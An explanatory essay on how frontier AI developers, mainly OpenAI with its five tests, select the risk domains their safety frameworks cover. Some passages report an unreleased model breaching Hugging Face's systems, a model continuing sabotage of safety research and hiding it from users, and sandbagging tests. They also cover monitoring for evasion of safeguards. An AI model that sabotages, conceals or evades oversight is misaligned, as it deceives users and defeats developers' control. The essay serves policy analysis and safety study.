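# How frontier AI developers say they choose which risks their safety frameworks cover

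## What a safety framework is and what choosing a risk domain involves

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about the most serious harms its models might cause or help someone cause. The developer names a few severe risks, sets a danger threshold for each and states what it will do once a model crosses one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies first published these policies voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

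Each framework covers a short list of risk domains, meaning areas of possible harm such as biological weapons or cyber attack. METR found that the three most common concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research. The frameworks differ in which other domains they include.

### From threat model to safeguard

The biological part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) shows how the components of a safety framework fit together. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but version 2 was still the published text in October 2026.

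OpenAI starts from a threat model, a description of who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and what the AI model contributes. Here the actor is a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon but lacks the expertise. A capable model could supply expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, which OpenAI expects would make terror attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent.

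OpenAI derives capability thresholds from this story, which are the levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would have had with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, comparable to those in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches "Critical" if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention.

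A threshold described in words is of little use without tests. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones because biological threats can do more damage, and it treats the results as indicators for the whole category. METR cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of such evaluations. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. Each test is a proxy for one step of the threat model, and none measures the likelihood of an attack.

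The last step is to apply safeguards. Before OpenAI releases a High-level model to outsiders, it requires security controls and protections against misuse that meet a standard in an appendix. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

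A threshold can change what a company does well before it releases a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. Weeks earlier, when it only suspected that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI had paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

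### Domain, threat model and threshold

A developer whose framework "covers biological weapons" has chosen the domain, decided which threat models within it to plan for, and set the level of ability that counts as dangerous. It can be inclusive in one of these three decisions and restrictive in another.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, shows the difference between choosing a risk domain and choosing which threats to cover within it. Google DeepMind (2024) chose biosecurity as a domain and said it might add chemical, radiological and nuclear risks later. Within biosecurity, it planned for an amateur who lacks the knowledge to obtain and misuse a known pathogen, and for an expert, with a doctorate or more, who could use a model to develop something new. It included amateurs because there are many of them and they currently lack the ability to cause this harm.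 It included experts because very few agents can cause exceptionally large harm, so even one more would matter. A framework that covered only the amateur would still list biosecurity as a domain.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) draws a similar line and describes the more capable actor in greater detail. For existing weapons, the concern is a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It reworded this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026, version history), but did not change the domain.

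A developer can change a domain's thresholds substantially while keeping the domain on its list, so comparing only the lists can miss these changes. Both the 2023 beta and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework cover biological weapons, but their thresholds differ. In the beta, OpenAI (2023) rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, even a weak one, because it considered weak novel threats an early sign of catastrophic ones. In the 2025 version, High concerns novices and known threats, and an expert's novel threat counts only at Critical, where it must be highly dangerous. OpenAI also removed from Critical the case of a model that lets anyone, even without training, create a known threat.

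### What happens to a domain left out

If a developer omits a risk domain, its framework contains no threshold for it. The framework then doesn't require the company to test new models for the relevant capabilities, or to add safeguards or pause, however alarming the test results. The company may still do these things at its own discretion, but outsiders have no commitment in the framework to hold it to.

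When a safety framework leaves out a risk, the developer's other policies often cover part of it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (a public account of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. The Model Spec covers how the model behaves, the campaigning limits cover how customers use it, and the investigations look at what users have already done. As OpenAI describes them, none of these measures makes a model's release depend on how persuasive it has proved to be, as a threshold would.

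Developers also revise such policies on a separate schedule. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risk. In October 2026 it announced a revision of that policy, which touches on deceptive activity, weapons and surveillance, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI has feelings?*.

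Developers may also address a risk without fully covering it in their main framework. In 2024 Google DeepMind was already running evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, although its framework set no thresholds for them. OpenAI has a formal Research Category for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet its tests for full tracking. It commits to studying these areas and lists "potential" responses, without the binding thresholds of a Tracked Category. A risk left out of one framework can also appear in another. For example, OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements.

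The protection that follows from including a domain also differs between developers. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic's framework has set out two responses to each threshold, the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so.

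### How the documents arose

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of required protections, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

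OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its framework, with four tracked categories, each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or below.

| Category in OpenAI's beta | What it took in | What made a model "critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Use of a model to disrupt computer systems | Unaided discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws across all software, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
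| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Help in creating any of the four | An expert can create a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone can create a known one, or the model can automate the whole production cycle |
| Persuasion | Changing people's beliefs or getting them to act, with tests for deception and social engineering | The power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
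| Model autonomy | Self-replication, adaptation and AI research | Survival and replication in the wild with minimal instruction, or escape from current security, or fully autonomous AI research |

Risk categories cover more than their names suggest. OpenAI, for instance, put its social engineering tests under persuasion, even though social engineering is a standard tool of cyber attackers. When a company removes or splits a category, it has to find a new place for several capabilities at once.

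Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024. Its domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, with no category for persuasion. Two of the three early frameworks therefore differed on whether to include persuasion, and neither company was yet working to a common standard.

The nearest thing to one came four days later. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the UK and Republic of Korea governments (2024) announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. By METR's count, four more companies joined later.

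Under the commitments, a signatory's framework should set out the thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and respect the international agreements that government has joined.

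The text does not define "severe" or name any domain that a framework must cover. The duty to explain applies to the thresholds, so a company that leaves out persuasion or nuclear weapons still meets this clause if it explains its thresholds for the domains it does cover. The signatories also affirmed that they would prioritise research on "societal risks", but that promise is separate from the framework and has no threshold.

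G42, Google DeepMind and Cohere signed the same commitments, but their frameworks cover different risks. In METR's December 2025 comparison, G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Google DeepMind had five areas by then, including harmful manipulation. Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, most of which the other companies leave to their ordinary product rules.

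### Criterion and rationale

A company may explain its list of risks with a selection criterion or a rationale. A selection criterion is a test that a risk must pass before the framework covers it, and that some risks can fail. A rationale is a reason for including a risk that is already on the list. Readers can use a criterion, but not a rationale, to check whether leaving a risk out was justified.

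OpenAI's beta framework provides a clear example of a rationale. It gives three considerations for "grouping and naming" its categories. Specially adapted models may show more ability in a particular area, specialists can build better tests for their own field, and separate categories allow targeted safeguards instead of broad, disruptive ones. OpenAI added that it wanted a fairly compact set for efficiency. These reasons explain why a company would divide risks into categories, but not why OpenAI chose the ones it did. They would apply equally to financial fraud, which has its own specialists and safeguards but was not on the list.

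Elsewhere in the beta, OpenAI came closer to giving a criterion. It said the four categories came from an effort to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. In principle, this test can exclude a category, because a further one is unnecessary if every catastrophe would trip an existing wire first. But OpenAI did not publish the scenarios or the candidates it had rejected, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. It also called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive".

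The three developers have since taken different approaches. In April 2025, OpenAI published five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category. Google DeepMind's 2024 method sets thresholds once the company has picked a domain, by working back from the main paths to harm to the minimal capabilities a model would need. For its choice of domains, the company cited preliminary research suggesting that powerful models were most likely to pose risks there. Anthropic writes in 2026 of the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Its definition of catastrophic, which includes existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, can exclude lesser harms, but Anthropic gives no rule for ranking the risks that remain.

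Developers that publish their criteria still use judgement in applying them. OpenAI applies its five tests as part of what it calls a "holistic risk assessment", after which it "may decide" to track a capability or only research it. Publishing the tests helps outsiders in a limited way, because they can apply the tests to a risk that OpenAI left out and ask which one it failed.

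## OpenAI's five tests for a tracked risk category

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses five tests to decide which capability areas become Tracked Categories, the areas it measures for each covered deployment. The three Tracked Categories in April 2025 were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### What each test requires

OpenAI applies the five tests to individual risks, not to whole capability areas. One risk that meets all five is enough for OpenAI to track the capability area it belongs to.

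| Test | What OpenAI requires | A risk that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | A feared disaster for which nobody can describe the steps |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for the harm | A danger that depends on an ability nobody knows how to test |
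| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | An accident that injures a few hundred people |
| Net new | Existing tools and resources, without frontier AI, could not produce the same outcome, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" | A crime that the same people could already commit as widely and as cheaply |
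| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it | A loss that builds up slowly and that institutions can repair |

The "plausible" test is easy to pass because it requires a pathway but no minimum probability. Even an unlikely chain of events qualifies if someone can describe it. The test also overlaps with "severe", since a plausible risk needs a pathway to severe harm and a severe risk needs a plausible threat model. It is hard to think of a risk that would pass one and fail the other, so OpenAI's five tests are closer to four.

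The "measurable" test doesn't specify how closely an evaluation must track the harm. A risk can meet the test before OpenAI has an evaluation for it, as long as OpenAI is able to construct or adopt one.

The severity bar in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no time limit. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts deaths and losses "from a single incident", but the Preparedness Framework has no such phrase, so readers can't tell whether small losses to millions of people over ten years would count as one severe harm. The bar covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses. A lasting loss of political freedom would not meet the bar unless it also caused enough of these harms. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

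Whether a harm is "net new" depends heavily on how someone describes it. Governments built biological weapons long before language models existed, so a biological attack is not new, but one by someone with only basic technical training would be. Because OpenAI treats scale, actor and cost as parts of the outcome, a narrow enough description makes almost any AI-assisted harm new.

The baseline for "net new" is also loosely defined. OpenAI asks whether the outcome is "currently" out of reach, but its example of a baseline is tools "available as of 2021". Suppose a model from 2024 can coach a novice through a dangerous procedure, and by 2026 anyone can download it. A new model that gives the same coaching adds little to the tools of 2026, but a lot to the tools of 2021. With a fixed early baseline, a new model does not look harmless just because earlier models had the same dangerous capability.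 However, OpenAI introduces the year with "e.g.", so it has not committed to 2021, and it uses 2024 for the self-improvement thresholds.

A harm passes the "instantaneous or irremediable" test if it meets either condition, so only a harm that is both gradual and repairable fails. A cyber attack that causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in a day passes even if companies recover within months. A slow harm passes if nobody could feasibly stop or repair it.

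OpenAI does not say when a gradual outcome counts as "realized", and this can decide whether a risk passes the test. If the outcome is realized when the first victims suffer, there may be years to respond. If it is realized only when the damage reaches the threshold for severe harm, people have already felt that damage, so every severe harm passes.

### How far the tests bind OpenAI

OpenAI describes the last step of its decision in two ways. It first says that where it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor" the capability as a Tracked Category or a Research Category. In the next paragraph, it says it treats a capability as a Tracked Category "if" the capability creates a risk that meets the five criteria. If an outsider shows that a risk meets the criteria, OpenAI should track it under the "if" wording, but under the "may" wording OpenAI can agree with the outsider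 and still decline to track it.

The result is clearer when a capability fails a test. It cannot become a Tracked Category, because Research Categories are for capabilities that do not meet the criteria. The tests therefore constrain OpenAI more when it wants to add a category than when it wants to leave one out.

Company leaders can make the decision without the Safety Advisory Group. The framework also gives no test-by-test results for any of the three Tracked Categories, so readers cannot see how OpenAI resolved ambiguities in the tests.

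### Where the tests came from

In a footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, "informed in part" its criteria, but it doesn't specify which ones it adopted or how it changed them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to Meta, which he had criticised for proposing it.

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework used a tripwire approach that judged the list of risk categories as a whole. The 2025 tests apply to one risk at a time, so OpenAI has to show that each category meets them, but no longer that the categories together cover the catastrophes it can foresee.

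### Biological weapons

Biological weapons pass all five tests, although two of the passes depend on a generous reading.

The pathway here is a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI divides this work into five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its evaluations test whether a model can supply critical information at each stage, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. They also test whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. These evaluations meet the "measurable" test to the extent that they predict what a real attacker could do.

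OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the most serious known ones could kill millions of people. It gives no death toll for a novice making a known agent, and some attacks of that kind would kill far fewer than thousands. The area still passes the severity test because only one of its threat models has to be severe enough.

The risk is net new because novices generally could not make biological weapons in 2021, although states could.

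The "instantaneous or irremediable" test is less straightforward, because an epidemic spreads over weeks or months and governments can respond with quarantines and vaccines. OpenAI's case is that society would have few safeguards against a new agent that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects. Death is also irremediable, but if that were enough, every risk that kills thousands of people would pass, and the test could exclude only risks whose damage is financial or whose injuries are treatable.

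### AI self-improvement

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It was part of "model autonomy" in the beta version of the framework. In 2025 OpenAI began tracking it separately and moved the other parts of model autonomy, such as self-replication, to Research Categories because it considered their threat models too immature.

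A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a research agent that outperforms human scientists or from a generation of progress taking one-fifth as long as in 2024, perhaps four weeks, with that pace held for several months.

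At High, OpenAI requires stronger security controls but lists no safeguards against misuse or misalignment for this category. It treats High as an early warning, and by that point it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

OpenAI says it tracks this risk because it is "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", which covers only three of its five tests. It doesn't mention the other two, measurability and severity, where the case for tracking the risk is weakest.

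OpenAI can measure how much faster its researchers work, but speed alone would not show whether the research is harmful. A fivefold acceleration might produce better medicines or models that nobody can control. OpenAI describes the acceleration as "hard-to-track". Mowshowitz adds that if the company waits to see several months of progress at four weeks per generation, it will have built at least three new generations of models before it recognises that it has reached Critical. He notes that this measure is only a backstop to the superhuman research agent, the sign that should appear earlier.

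On severity, OpenAI gives no estimate of the deaths or damage self-improvement could cause. It describes a scenario in which capabilities and risks emerge too quickly for its oversight to identify and mitigate them, and people may lose control of the AI system. It does not describe what would happen next. Faster research could make biological or cyber attacks more dangerous, or produce a danger that nobody has described. Self-improvement is therefore more a multiplier of other risks than a complete threat model.

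The risk easily passes the "net new" test, since nothing available in 2021 could automate AI research. Oddly, the threshold for High uses a 2024 baseline instead. Mowshowitz asks why, pointing out that OpenAI would already have been very close to High when version 2 appeared if it had compared its researchers' work with their work in 2021.

"Potentially irremediable" is also weaker than the published test, which requires the harm to be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. A strict application of all five tests would probably have left self-improvement among the Research Categories. There is a good precautionary case for tracking it anyway, because a company that waits for a precise account of the harm may have little time left to respond. But that argument supports using judgement where the tests give no clear answer.

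### Large-scale fraud

Fraud is a harder case, because it may fail the tests even though its harm is familiar and can be counted. OpenAI does not discuss fraud in the framework, so the answer depends on how the tests are worded. In a hypothetical case, criminals use AI models to hold millions of convincing conversations at once, in many languages and with cloned voices. Over several years, victims lose hundreds of billions of dollars more than they would have lost to ordinary fraud.

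This risk is plausible and probably measurable. OpenAI could test how often a model deceives volunteers or simulated victims. Actual losses would also depend on banks, payment systems and the police, but tests that ask a model laboratory questions similarly leave out factors that would affect a real biological attack.

Severity depends on whether OpenAI would add up losses from many separate crimes, which its definition does not specify. Someone could also argue that fraud mostly moves money from victims to criminals, so the "economic damage" is smaller than the sum stolen.

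Criminal groups ran large fraud call centres before 2021. AI changes how many victims one person can reach and how much each attempt costs, and OpenAI counts both scale and cost when judging whether a risk is new. Only the increase over ordinary fraud is new, so that increase has to meet the severity bar by itself, as it does in the imagined case.

On the most natural reading, large-scale fraud fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. Each victim feels the loss at once, but one person's loss is nowhere near severe. The combined loss is severe, but it accumulates over years and is at least partly repairable, since banks can delay suspicious payments and governments can compensate victims in that time.

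If forged messages and cloned voices set off a run on several large banks within hours, the harm could pass OpenAI's tests because it might be both immediate and severe. But such an attack would rely on persuading people, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the criteria.

How fraud leads to harm is clearer than how self-improvement does, and the harm is easier to measure. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because its worst outcome might be irreversible, even though the company cannot say what that outcome would be. Under the same tests, a well-understood harm can grow very large without qualifying as a tracked category if it grows slowly and institutions can repair it.

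### What requiring all five does to errors

A risk has to pass all five tests, so a mistake on any one of them can keep a real danger off the list. Suppose each test wrongly excludes a real danger one time in ten, and the mistakes are independent. The probability that a real danger passes all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so OpenAI would leave out about 41 per cent of real dangers. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require each test to wrongly exclude a real danger only about one time in fifty.

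Requiring a risk to pass all five tests also keeps out false alarms. If a risk that poses no real danger has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test independently, it has about a 3 per cent chance of passing all five. If OpenAI required a risk to pass at least four, it would exclude about 8 per cent of real dangers but admit about 19 per cent of false alarms.

These error rates are illustrative, and the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If "plausible" and "severe" amount to one test, the share of real dangers left out falls from 41 to 34 per cent. If every test wrongly excludes the same dangers, the share falls to 10 per cent. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Adding a test leaves more real dangers off the list, unless the other tests already exclude all the dangers it excludes.

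Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm uses up OpenAI's staff time and computing power, and may delay a release. A missed danger has no binding threshold, although OpenAI may still study it as a Research Category.

OpenAI says it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, so it can correct some of these mistakes, for example by adding a risk once someone finds a pathway it had overlooked. But the definition excludes gradual, repairable harms, so they will fail at every review, however large they become, unless OpenAI changes the test.

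### The case against a list of named risks

Mowshowitz objects to the method itself, so applying the tests better would not satisfy him. He argues that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong, while a sufficiently capable AI system might cause harm in a way nobody had described. He considers it "doomed" to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially when a model can act autonomously.

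Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI gave up something useful. By his account, the earlier framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", threats that nobody had yet identified. Under version 2, OpenAI revises the framework once such a threat becomes known. He worries that this will be too late, since a preparedness policy is meant to evaluate risks long before they become problems.

The best defense of the tests is that a short list concentrates effort. When it announced them, OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Each Tracked Category needs a threat model, thresholds, evaluations for every covered deployment and safeguards that the company can defend to its own reviewers. Specialists who work on a remote danger have less time for the risks from biological weapons. OpenAI also cannot set a threshold if it has no idea what the danger is, because it could not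 say which ability would make it halt development.

Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He was content to see nuclear and radiological risks move to the Research Categories, because he agrees that a company has to prioritise. He also grants that a company has good reason to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts.

The reply is a convincing defence of having few thresholds, but a company can also take precautions that don't depend on naming the harm. OpenAI moved in this direction in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by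 reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, regardless of risk domain.

OpenAI had, however, identified the danger more than a year before the breach. It already tracked cybersecurity, and in version 2 it warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Its safeguards still did not prevent the breach, so the episode supports Mowshowitz's call for broader precautions more than his claim that the list was too narrow. OpenAI now says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

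### Whether OpenAI has replaced version 2

OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by early November 2026. It announced the rewrite in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post on 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. It gave no date and did not mention the five tests.

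Version 2 continued to govern important decisions in the meantime. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI's September announcement that it had classified Astra as Critical linked to the Preparedness Framework's page from April 2025.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI published an update. The company had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review does not have to produce a new version.

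In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was developing a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The list of safety publications on OpenAI's *Safety* page showed no new Preparedness Framework among its entries from 7 October to 9 November. The five tests therefore remained as OpenAI had written them in April 2025, and the August post gave no indication of whether the rewrite would keep them.

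A later OpenAI proposal would make the choice of risk domains less important. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company called for AI developers to share a series of capability thresholds and to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. A developer could apply such a threshold without first deciding which harms a model might cause, which would answer part of Mowshowitz's objection. But it would still need threat models to decide which safeguards a model requires against biological misuse or cyber attack.

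## Measurability as a condition for tracking a risk

A danger that nobody knows how to test for does not meet OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, however serious it might be. OpenAI asks for evaluations of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, so an evaluation has to measure some ability of the model, and that ability has to rise and fall with the danger.

A test helps track a risk only if it accurately measures a capability and that capability is a good guide to the danger. A multiple-choice biology exam may accurately measure a model's knowledge, but that knowledge is a poor guide to the danger if most would-be attackers fail because they lack laboratory skills. The model's skill at coaching someone through laboratory work may be a much better guide, but the exam doesn't measure it.

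### What "measurable" could mean

A company could call a risk measurable because an evaluation for it already exists, because someone could build one, or because an evaluation's result would establish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A risk meets OpenAI's measurability condition if the company could build or adopt an evaluation for it, so OpenAI cannot keep a risk off its list just by never building one. But OpenAI judges for itself what it could build, and it sets no time limit for the work. Researchers could probably build a decent test within ten years for many dangers that they cannot measure today.

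The strictest requirement is that an evaluation's result be enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI aims for this when it says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning that a signal that a model has crossed a threshold is usually right, and that few models cross it without triggering the signal.

OpenAI's actual procedure is looser. It runs automated tests of "proxies" for each threshold and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by human experts. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If a test result had to be decisive, biological weapons and AI self-improvement would probably both fail to qualify as "measurable".

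OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that a low score on some evaluations helps rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. This makes sense when the test is easier than the real task. For example, a model that cannot explain a laboratory procedure is unlikely to coach a novice through it, but it may coach poorly even if it can explain the procedure perfectly.

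A low score is informative only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the best available tools and settings. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on the capability people might get from the model.

Cybersecurity risk is easier to measure than biological risk because testers can directly observe a model performing the dangerous task, such as developing a working exploit. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. No company can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so biological evaluations have to rely on proxies.

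### The Research Categories

OpenAI gives two reasons for making a capability a Research Category instead of a Tracked Category. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on in the Tracked Categories. OpenAI does not say which reason applies to each of its five Research Categories, so the middle column below is an inference from its descriptions.

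| Research Category | Likely ground | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Immature threat model | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, and decide on further requirements as the category matures |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) | Weakens safeguards | Find a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
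| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Immature threat model | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards (for example, by deceiving overseers) | Weakens safeguards | Require the case for the safeguards to withstand this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings | Strengthen safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government |

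For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI's binding table requires no protection against the model itself acting harmfully. The response to Long-range Autonomy would add a report on such protection, but OpenAI calls that response only "potential". A commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is right about the binding table, but would be wrong if OpenAI treated the Long-range Autonomy response as an obligation.

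For Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, the only response is to move it to the tracked list. OpenAI does not say what finding would trigger the move, or what it would do in the meantime.

OpenAI does commit to some work on every Research Category, though it sets no deadlines. It will develop the threat models, invest in better measurement and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also reviews each category periodically and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend changes to the framework or to internal practice.

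Better measurement could lead OpenAI to move a capability with an immature threat model from the Research Categories to the Tracked Categories. It would not be enough for Sandbagging or Undermining Safeguards, because neither would directly cause severe harm, even if OpenAI could measure it perfectly. Both may therefore stay in the Research Categories permanently, which matters more because the responses attached to them are not binding.

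OpenAI has not announced any promotions, and in July 2026 it still described Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards as Research Categories.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does, however, include a "Research Category Update" on each of those two, summarising tests by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent. It found no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage. When testers placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs, the same rate as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In 76 per cent of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user.

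For the Sandbagging update, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, but Sol's accuracy did not drop. OpenAI included no such update for Long-range Autonomy, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, or Nuclear and Radiological.

### Why a company might insist on measurement

OpenAI doesn't set out a full argument for the "measurable" test, but its documents contain most of the steps. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had as its "central thesis" that protection against catastrophic risk requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed. A company can keep a promise to act at a threshold only if it notices when a model reaches it, which requires measurement.

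Outsiders also need a measurement, because without one they cannot distinguish a company that found no danger from one that did not look properly. A threshold that nobody can apply may even do harm by making the framework look more protective than it is. By this argument, a company should set thresholds only for dangers it can measure.

Anthropic's early experience supports the claim that companies struggle to keep promises they cannot measure. Its 2023 policy called for a safety margin in its tests to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin. It could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on rough predictions and what it had observed so far. It judged that this posed minimal risk and noted the problem in its new policy.

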